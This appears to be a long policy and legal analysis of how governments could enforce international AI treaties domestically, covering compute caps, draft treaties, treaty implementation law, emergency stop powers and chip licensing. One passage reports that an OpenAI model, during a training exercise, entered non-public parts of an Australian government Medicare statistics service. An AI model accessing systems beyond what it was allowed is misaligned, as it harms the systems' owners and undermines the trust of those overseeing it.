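# Domestic enforcement of international AI treaties: whether governments can police their own companies, laboratories and agencies

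## What an AI treaty asks governments to do at home

Domestic enforcement of an international AI treaty is what a government does to make the people and organisations under its jurisdiction obey the treaty's rules. A treaty binds the states that accept it, known as its parties. It does not by itself bind the companies that build most advanced AI, which train their models on privately owned chips. A limit agreed between governments therefore applies to a developer only through the law of the country where the developer works. The same is true of universities and, with some complications, of the state's own laboratories, ministries and armed forces.

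No treaty in force limits how large or how capable an AI system may be. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, usually by capping the computation used to train a model. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Drafters favour this kind of cap because computation on this scale needs thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that officials can count. Whether officials do count them depends on a government's enforcement capacity, meaning its laws, staff, money and information, and its political freedom to act against powerful firms.

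### From the treaty to the data centre

Suppose a government has accepted a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs, and a company on its territory plans a run five times that size. In most countries, the treaty alone gives no official the power to stop it. The legislature has to pass a statute that bans such runs and puts an agency in charge of enforcement. Lawyers call the statute and the regulations and agencies that follow from it national implementation, which can take years. The agency has to know who holds enough chips to attempt such a run, which in practice means a register or a licence. Its inspectors have to check that the chips in the building match those on the licence and are doing the work the company declared. If they find a forbidden run, someone must have the power to cut the electricity, seize the hardware, fine the company or prosecute its managers. Officials have to stop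 the run before it finishes, because the finished model is a file that its owner can copy.

If any one of these steps fails, the effort spent on the others is wasted. An agency with no right to enter a company's premises has to rely on the company's own paperwork. If inspectors can enter but there is no penalty for violations, they can do little to stop a training run.

Verification is how other parties, or an international body, check that a state is complying with the treaty. People easily confuse it with domestic enforcement because both involve inspectors and data centres. A foreign inspector who finds an undeclared hall of chips in Texas or Guizhou can report it, but only American or Chinese officials can lawfully shut it down. Either activity can succeed without the other. A government might police its companies thoroughly but be unable to prove it to a suspicious rival. Or the rival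 might learn, from satellite images or a defector, of a violation that the government had never noticed and has no legal power to end.

When a company breaks the ceiling, the other parties will want to know whether its government was unwilling or unable to stop it. An unwilling government may want the model for itself or fear the company's friends in parliament. A government that was unable to act may never have found the chips, or may have found them and lost in court. The two cases need different remedies. Trade sanctions do not produce inspectors in a country that has none, and money for inspectors is wasted on a government that is helping the company to cheat. But the two cases look much alike from abroad, and they also overlap, because a government's capacity to enforce depends on its past budgets. If a finance ministry never funds inspectors, the country cannot enforce the treaty, and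 outsiders will struggle to establish whether the ministry intended that.

### Why states break treaties

Scholars of international relations have argued for three decades over which of these explanations matters more. In their 1993 article *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states mostly try to keep their treaties, because they negotiate agreements to suit their interests, save effort by following a settled rule instead of recalculating each time, and feel some obligation to honour what they signed. When states fall short, they argued, the usual causes are unclear treaty language, limited state capacity and the time a society needs to change. The article pays particular attention to regulatory treaties, in which governments make the promises and private actors have to change their conduct. A state may sign in good faith and then lack the scientists, officials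 or money to make its industry obey. Chayes and Chayes therefore put little faith in sanctions, which are costly and seldom used, and recommended reporting, technical help and the patient settlement of disputes.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that a high rate of compliance with treaties does not show that enforcement is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign and tend to sign those that require little of them, so the treaties that would have needed enforcement are largely missing from the record. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a party gains by cheating while the rest comply, and the larger the punishment the others must be ready to impose.

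A ban on training runs above 10^30 FLOP would have perfect compliance today without a single inspector, since nobody can afford such a run. A ban above 10^24 FLOP would forbid what companies already do for profit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and neither was the largest model of its day. A treaty at that level would therefore be very deep by the measure of Downs and his co-authors, and parties would have strong reasons to overlook violations by a favoured firm.

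This does not refute Chayes and Chayes, because a deep treaty also requires more administrative capacity from the state, so honest failures should rise along with dishonest ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was fairly deep and worked well. Its members paid for poorer countries to convert their factories, as Chayes and Chayes would advise, and they also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which is closer to the advice of their critics. For AI, the two accounts probably describe different parties, or the same party at different times. Most of the evidence for which account fits a given case is domestic: whether the country passed the statute, whether it funded the agency, and whether the agency ever acted against a company that the government liked.

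### What MIRI's draft would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025 its researchers published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would hold AI below that level until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. The draft is still useful here because four of its articles impose duties that a government can carry out only by acting on people within its own borders.

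Under Article IV, a party must prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The state therefore has to enforce both a ban and a permit system, and it has to find out how large a run will be before the run begins, when only the developer knows.

Under Article V of the draft treaty, each party has 120 days to find and consolidate every covered chip cluster on its territory. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the duty covers start-ups, university departments and hedge funds as well as giant data centres. Intelligence agencies and domestic police forces would search for the clusters using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity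 data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. A government that needs a new statute to compel owners to report their chips would have to pass it before the treaty entered into force, or miss the deadline.

A cluster small enough to fall outside the 16-chip threshold can lawfully run unmonitored, yet it can still perform training runs that need the state's approval. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and real runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so sixteen chips manage about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. At this rate they need some five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes such a cluster an impractical way to train a forbidden model. But they reach 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval, in about 18 days. For runs in this range, the government cannot rely on hardware monitoring and has to use the ordinary tools of law: a duty to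 apply for a permit, tip-offs from employees, and a penalty large enough to make people apply.

Article VIII obliges each party to prevent banned research, chiefly work on better training algorithms and work that would defeat the treaty's verification. This is the most intrusive of the duties and the easiest to mistake for an optional one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a cluster limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after the next, and by the third year a single chip would exceed it. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same body of work, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A government that policed chips but not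 research would soon have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues call undesirable and possibly infeasible. They are somewhat reassured because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research.

Article IX of the draft requires each party to create or empower an agency that can impose penalties. The proposed methods for checking on research are interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering, all of which require a body with staff, legal powers and a budget. Articles XI and XII provide separately for action against states that fail in their duties.

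Some of these duties are much harder than others. The largest training runs use thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, and their owners are few and well known. A determined government with a statute in place could probably supervise those sites within months. The $500,000 clusters and the researchers are far more numerous and harder to spot, and a willing government is most likely to fail at supervising them.

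### An earlier draft compared

An earlier draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), includes some of the same requirements in looser language. It also starts from a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

| Duty of each government | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|
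| Prohibit | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP |
| Supervise | Training runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Development and use of systems from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP |
| Account for chips | Find and consolidate clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Report the amount and location of "large concentrations" |
| Control research | Prevent banned research | No separate ban on research into algorithms |
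| Enforce | Create or empower an agency that can impose penalties | Take "appropriate measures", including building the infrastructure for enforcement |

Banning the possession of AI systems would give governments a very different task from banning their training. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use and stops the training of larger ones. The 2023 draft forbids anyone to possess a system above the ceiling, and the relevant article makes no exception for models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both above the ceiling, and their makers released them for anyone to download. A government that took the clause literally would have to search for copies on private computers across the country, which is more like suppressing pirated films than inspecting reactors.

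Unclear language, the first item on Chayes and Chayes's list, is also a problem. Miotti defines FLOP as single-precision operations, which are calculations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because this is faster. A company could argue that a very large run in lower precision contains few operations that count under the treaty. Courts should reject this argument, but the company needs only enough doubt to delay an agency's order until the run is over. The phrase "large concentrations" of hardware is similarly unclear. MIRI's figure of 16 H100-equivalents has other problems, but it does give inspectors a specific number to check against.

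The older draft deals better with capacity in one respect. Its Article IV commits every party to prepare emergency plans and test them regularly, to show that it can halt a training run before or immediately after the run crosses the ceiling, or cut off public access to a dangerous model. These drills provide evidence of what a state can do without anyone having to guess its motives. A state that has stopped a practice run cannot easily claim after a real violation that it had no means of acting, and a failed drill shows early that a state needs help.

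The draft also requires governments to investigate credible threats and to report suspected developers of highly dangerous systems to the United Nations Security Council, though a government probably would not often report its own leading company. In a later article, each party accepts responsibility for regulating developers under its jurisdiction whose activities could threaten national or global security. The draft's other obligations depend on this principle, but the article does not specify what powers or how many staff would be enough.

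### Why the dependence is easy to miss

The main argument for MIRI's treaty, by Scher and colleagues, focuses mainly on threats from other states. Their examples of actors who might defeat the agreement are countries outside it and secret projects that member states support. They aim their measures against the spread of chips primarily at non-members, and their means of enforcement begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They mention a "rogue actor" in general terms, but their examples don't include a private company that defies a government sincerely trying to comply. They expect domestic enforcement to use both existing and new powers, and note that the United States already restricts exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and limits the publication of some nuclear research.

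A reasonable defence of this emphasis is that the American and Chinese governments would presumably find the means to control a handful of companies if they came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, so the main difficulty would be convincing them. This argument is convincing for the largest data centres. It is weaker for small clusters and for research, where even a frightened government has to find people it has never heard of. It is weaker still for the smaller countries that the coalition would need to bring in, many of which have never regulated AI chips.

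Work on verification tends to have the same gap, mostly by design. The major papers examine how one state could gain confidence about what another state's chips are being used for, and they exclude enforcement, or the legal and commercial frictions of monitoring private firms. This is a fair division of labour for engineers, but it means that a proposal for a tamper-proof monitor usually assumes the monitor is already installed. Before that, a legislature would have to require the device, an agency would have to approve it, and the data centre's owner would have to lose, or decide not to bring, a lawsuit over trade secrets.

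### The US-China dialogue and its incident channel

The arrangement that the United States and China made in September 2026 is far more limited than either draft, but it runs into the same difficulty. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. In the same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. China's foreign ministry calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House prefers "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super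 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected it to meet by November.

UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. We found no report that they held it, moved it or called it off.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise concerns the two governments' own forces, so each would have to police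 itself.

The incident channel depends on companies. Before Washington can warn Beijing, a developer must notice that something has gone wrong and tell its government, and an official must decide that the event is serious enough to pass on. Somebody in Beijing must then know what to do with the message. The leaders' agreement covers only the communication between capitals. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's concern, expressed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical accident as an attack.

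Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has pointed out that both governments first need incident reporting at home. An incident at OpenAI shows why. The company disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. It said it had found no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. Had the service belonged to a Chinese ministry, an American official could have used the channel between the two capitals to explain the intrusion only if OpenAI had noticed it and told someone in government in time.

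Miotti's 2023 draft would set up a hotline between national leaders and a second channel for civilian developers, who would have to share evidence of dangerous AI development. It would also protect whistleblowers. As far as public information shows, the September agreement includes only the hotline.

Domestic rules may still enter the talks through discussion of pre-release testing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. An exchange of methods would bind neither government, but a common requirement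 would be a small treaty duty, and each government would need a law and an agency to impose it on its own firms.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely reason for the United States not to have made such a commitment. It has experienced regulators in other dangerous industries and could surely staff an office to receive incident reports. But in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and at the November summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted by VOA. China's intentions are harder to judge from outside. According to EconoTimes, its public summary of the September agreement did not list checks on models before release among the subjects of the dialogue.

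## Turning treaty duties into national law

Countries differ in how a treaty becomes law that binds a company. British ministers can ratify a treaty, but only Parliament can change the rights and duties of private persons, so a company in London can ignore a ratified treaty until an Act implements it. Under the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions capable of binding everyone take effect in the courts once the government has published them, a principle lawyers call direct effect.

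The United States falls between the two. Its Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, yet the Supreme Court has held since 1829 that some treaties take effect as domestic law only after Congress legislates. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to make Texas obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice because Congress had passed no statute to carry out the treaties behind it, even though those treaties bound the United States.

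Direct effect would do little for an AI treaty anywhere. Article I of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues provides that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. A Dutch judge could not convict a company under that sentence because it contains no offence by a private person and no penalty. Other parts of the draft would need rewriting before they could go into a criminal code. Under Article II, for example, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. American prosecutors must prove intent where it is part of the crime, so Congress would do better to make exceeding the limit an offence in itself.

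Legislatures usually leave technical limits to regulations, which an agency can change without a new vote. An AI treaty would need this flexibility, since Scher and colleagues expect the thresholds to change and want an international technical body to keep a list of permitted training methods. In the United States, an international decision to change a threshold would need a regulation to put it into effect and a statute authorising that regulation. A federal appeals court held in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce.

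In a federation, the government that signs a treaty may also lack the power to pass the laws that implement it. Canada's federal government can conclude treaties on any subject, but since the *Labour Conventions* ruling of 1937 the provinces have had to pass the necessary laws on matters within their jurisdiction. The US Congress, by contrast, can implement a valid treaty even on a subject otherwise outside its powers (*Missouri v. Holland*, 1920), but it cannot order state officials to run a federal programme (*Printz v. United States*, 1997). Most of the American police who would help to find chip clusters under the MIRI draft work for states, counties and cities, so the federal government could request or pay for their help but not order it.

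### How long the Chemical Weapons Convention took

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the best measurements of how long this process takes, because it too regulates private companies that make useful and dangerous things in the same plants. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from the London non-profit VERTIC, explains that a state that ratifies must then pass penal legislation under Article VII and control the making, transfer and use of toxic chemicals under Article VI. Article VII also requires the state to extend its criminal law to its own citizens abroad.

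The Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, after spending some of that time adding conditions, including a presidential right to refuse certain inspections. The Commerce Department issued its regulations for chemical companies at the end of December 1999. International inspectors first visited American commercial plants in May 2000, about three years after the treaty took effect. MIRI's draft sets a 120-day deadline for consolidating chip clusters. At the Convention's pace, Congress would pass a statute about 14 months after that deadline, and inspections would begin more than two and a half years after the deadline.

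Other governments avoided the delay by legislating first. Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996. China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that central and local bodies carry out the treaty under a joint meeting of ministries. An AI treaty could require this order by entering into force only when the main parties have their statutes and agencies in place. But companies could keep training larger models while the legislatures debated.

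The *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) provides a wider record. It is an annual count by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. The OPCW checks for seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable chemical plant. They include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and a legal basis for regulations.

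| Parties to the Convention | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation covering all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Legislation covering some of them | 35 | 36 |
| No legislation reported | 47 | 27 |
| Full powers for inspectors to enter facilities | 95 | 118 |

Twenty-eight years after the treaty entered into force, about a third of its 193 parties still lacked the minimum legislation. The number that had it grew by 23 in 12 years, and at that rate the remaining 63 would need about three more decades. Every party except Somalia had named a national authority for the treaty, which suggests that governments find it much easier to designate an office than to give it powers.

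These figures rest on what states report about themselves, and some told the OPCW that they had no full overview of their own laws. The figures also count only statutes and regulations, so a country can score perfectly without ever having prosecuted anyone. Of the 27 states with no reported legislation, 25 had a draft at some stage, though some drafts had been stuck for years. Only nine of the 27 answered the organisation's latest request for information. The drafts probably waited behind other bills because no domestic group was pressing for them. Bad faith seems unlikely to explain most of the delays, since few of these governments can have wanted to protect a chemical weapons industry.

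The OPCW's figures on amendments are more worrying for an AI treaty whose thresholds have to change. In 2019 the parties added new entries to Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list of chemicals, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. The changes bound every party from 7 June 2020. Five years later the OPCW could confirm that they had taken effect in the law of 82 parties and 12 more were working on it. In some of the 82 the change was automatic. A national statute that refers to the treaty's current list can stay current without further action, while one that copies the list may need a new bill each time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as fast as Scher and colleagues expect, five years would be far too long to wait for national laws to lower their limits.

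### Limits from the American courts

The leading case on how far a treaty crime can reach arose under the 1998 Implementation Act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, discovered that her friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She spread toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, causing one minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) all nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. The majority found no clear sign that Congress had meant the Act to cover a local assault that a state could prosecute, so it did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed Congress to cover one. Justices Scalia and Thomas thought the Act plainly covered Bond's conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent. Scalia also rejected the reasoning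 of *Missouri v. Holland*.

*Bond* poses little danger to a ban on large training runs. A data centre full of imported chips that serves customers across the country is interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The risk is greater where the treaty covers a person with a few machines, or a researcher who sells nothing (research bans also raise free-speech questions). Courts are likely to read a vague statute narrowly in such cases. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and may need refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. American drafters would have to settle the definition before passage to avoid leaving it to a judge.

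The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this to raisins that the government required growers to hand over, so it would surely apply to chips that officials carried away for public use. If a rule only restricts what owners do with their chips, courts instead weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations against the character of the government's action, and they give owners of commercial goods less protection than owners of land. A company that had to abandon one training run but could use the same chips to serve customers would probably receive no compensation.

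MIRI's duty to consolidate chip clusters falls between the two, because owners might keep legal title to the hardware but lose control over where it is kept. At the draft's 2025 prices, compensation for a million H100s would be about $31 billion. The clause would not prevent the seizure, since owners normally sue for payment afterwards. Congress anticipated such claims in the 1998 Act, which lets companies sue the United States if international inspectors take their property.

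### Who could stop a training run today

A government that learns in late 2026 that a private company is training a model the government considers too dangerous may want to stop the run that night. None of the four jurisdictions below appears to have a statute that lets an official do so on the ground that the run is too large.

| Jurisdiction | Nearest express power | What it covers | Power that officials might stretch |
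|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None in federal law | – | Export controls; Defense Production Act; emergency economic powers |
| European Union | European Commission, AI Act, Article 93 | Models on the EU market | Risk-reduction measures for a model already on sale |
| United Kingdom | None | – | Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators, 2023 generative AI measures, Article 21 | Services offered to the public | Data Security Law, Article 24 |

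The United States has no single comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), but it has come close to issuing a stop order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence for exports of two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Just Security, Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend access by anyone who was not a US national, and said the government was worried about ways of bypassing the models' safety controls. The government did not publish the letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), its legal grounds were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation under which the department can tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item.

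Export law covers sending technology abroad and also its "release" to a foreigner inside the country. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether either describes a customer who types prompts into a model on an American server, and notes that the department itself has said potential access is not a release. The department's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter before Congress, saying it resulted from an evaluation of the model's risks, S&P Global reported. Even if the courts accepted the theory, an order of this kind would be an awkward way to stop training. It could remove every foreign engineer from a project, which might cripple the work, but a team of US citizens could lawfully continue.

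The US government's other options are no better suited to the task. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, so he might try to assign a company's chips to other work. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a declared emergency and some foreign interest in the property. If the president acted without statutory authority, the company would cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War.

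These powers worry even people who do not object to safety rules as such. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the president can pull a model from the market without published reasons, fixed criteria or an appeal, and could use this power to punish a company for its opinions. The claim about appeals goes slightly too far, since a company can still bring a constitutional challenge, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from ordinary judicial review. A treaty partner such as China would have a different concern, because it could not rely on a power that an American court might strike down or the next president might decline to use.

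Other federal action has concentrated on the release of finished models. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the administration had not published its framework or said which models it covered. A bipartisan bill would come closer to an express power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm"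 (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

The European Commission has the clearest statutory powers of the four. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, so officials may hear of a training run before it ends. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. The Commission could try to use its powers against further training of a model already on sale, though they do not seem to cover a new model's first training run.

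In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order them to do anything. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers strong powers over AI companies, but only when someone acquires control of a company or an asset. The remaining option is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities or confiscate property, with or without compensation. Ministers would have to show that an emergency threatened serious damage and that existing law was too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and Parliament can end them sooner, so they would be poorly suited to administering a permanent ceiling on training, though ministers could defensibly use them to stop a single alarming training run.

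Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service under the interim measures of 2023, but Article 2 of those measures excludes research and development that the company does not offer to the public. Research ethics rules, also from 2023, come closer to covering training itself because they let an ethics committee suspend or end a project, though the committee usually belongs to the institution whose work it reviews. Article 24 of the Data Security Law provides for national-security review of data processing and makes the resulting decisions final. Since every training run processes data, a Chinese official could probably find a legal basis for stopping one.

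### State laws and the White House Accord

Some American states have moved ahead of Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with civil fines imposed after a violation. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, so a company could exceed the treaty's limit many times over without falling under the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows the California model in most respects. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have restricted training. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would gain some protection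 from lawsuits in return.

Congress may override parts of these laws, along with Illinois's SB 315. President Trump has tried to curb state AI laws by executive order, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that none of the federal attempts had become a statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants stricter state rules to survive. A statute implementing a treaty would override conflicting state laws in any case, but the state offices that receive incident reports would still have staff who know the industry. Few federal offices now have such staff.

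The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An outside auditor then repeats the check, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems they find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

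Officials cannot stop a training run on the grounds that a company has broken the Accord, but the Accord could still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can shape what courts regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive the public about what they do. Both remedies come only after the harm has occurred. The Accord's auditors may be its most useful contribution to a future treaty, if they gain access to training runs and a later statute requires them to report to an agency.

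### Twenty countries without a frontier developer

A treaty would also need laws in countries that build no leading models but have data centres, universities and chips. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026, counting the European Union as one. It reviewed each provision for duties to assess systemic risks, test models, enforce prohibitions and report serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

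Four in five of the responsible bodies were given their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on the results. The prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities, so the authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse a system. A treaty like MIRI's would require them to act on the size of a training run, before anyone has used the model.

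The study is a working paper, and its count of provisions gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a major prohibition. Schwab and colleagues also chose countries that host no frontier developer, so weak duties on developers are partly to be expected. Still, they argue that these governments can close many of the gaps now, before countries agree on which capabilities to prohibit. The chemical weapons record supports acting early. A country that waits for the treaty before drafting its law may still have no law decades later, as is true of some parties to the chemical weapons treaty.

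## Licensing chips, data centres and AI developers

An agency can find out who is able to carry out a large training run by requiring a licence, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. The law bans unlicensed activity, and applicants have to hand over information to get a licence. This works well on people who want to stay in business, but people with something to hide do not apply, so licensing depends on the agency's ability to detect unlicensed operators.

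### What a licence can attach to

An AI statute could require a licence at any of five points, which differ mainly in who already holds the information the agency needs.

| Licence on | Who holds the information | What an unlicensed actor looks like to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Manufacturers, distributors and resellers | A serial number missing from the register, or a buyer who cannot account for a delivery |
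| Data centre | The operator, its builders and the electricity company | A building with a large, steady electrical load and no declaration |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | An ordinary customer, unless the provider checks |
| Training run | The developer and, in part, the owner of the chips | A licensed data centre doing undeclared work |
| Developer | The company, its investors and its staff | A team that has hired researchers and is looking for chips |

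Chips are easiest to count when they leave the factory, because so few companies make them. After that, governments need a register to keep count. Under Article V of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each party lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster and updates the list at least every 90 days. An owner who wants to move chips needs approval, and the government must give the international technical body 14 days' notice. Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, since an owner could otherwise write off good chips as scrap. The register omits chips outside covered clusters. Governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these, because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain once officials have catalogued the clusters.

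Licensing a data centre is complicated because one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third the work running on them. A US export rule of January 2025 applied the licence to the operator. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), an approved company could have built data centres in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and has since rescinded it.

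A draft rule from early 2026 would have increased scrutiny with the size of the cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of more would have had to disclose how they used the chips and admit American inspectors, and those wanting 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed their government to negotiate. The department withdrew the draft within weeks. Both were export rules, but a domestic licence could use the same tiers.

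Licensing developers works well for a handful of well-known firms, because a regulator can cover everything a company does in one file. It works least well for new teams, because outsiders can see almost no sign of them until they buy or rent chips.

### One training run, from application to revocation

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed account of a training-run licence, in Article IV. A company planning a run of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling, would apply to its own government, which must report the run to the technical body before training starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff may examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they get too little access. The code may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China in the data centre must then approve the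 run in writing. Either can refuse or ask for changes, so a company in France would need the consent of two foreign governments as well as its own.

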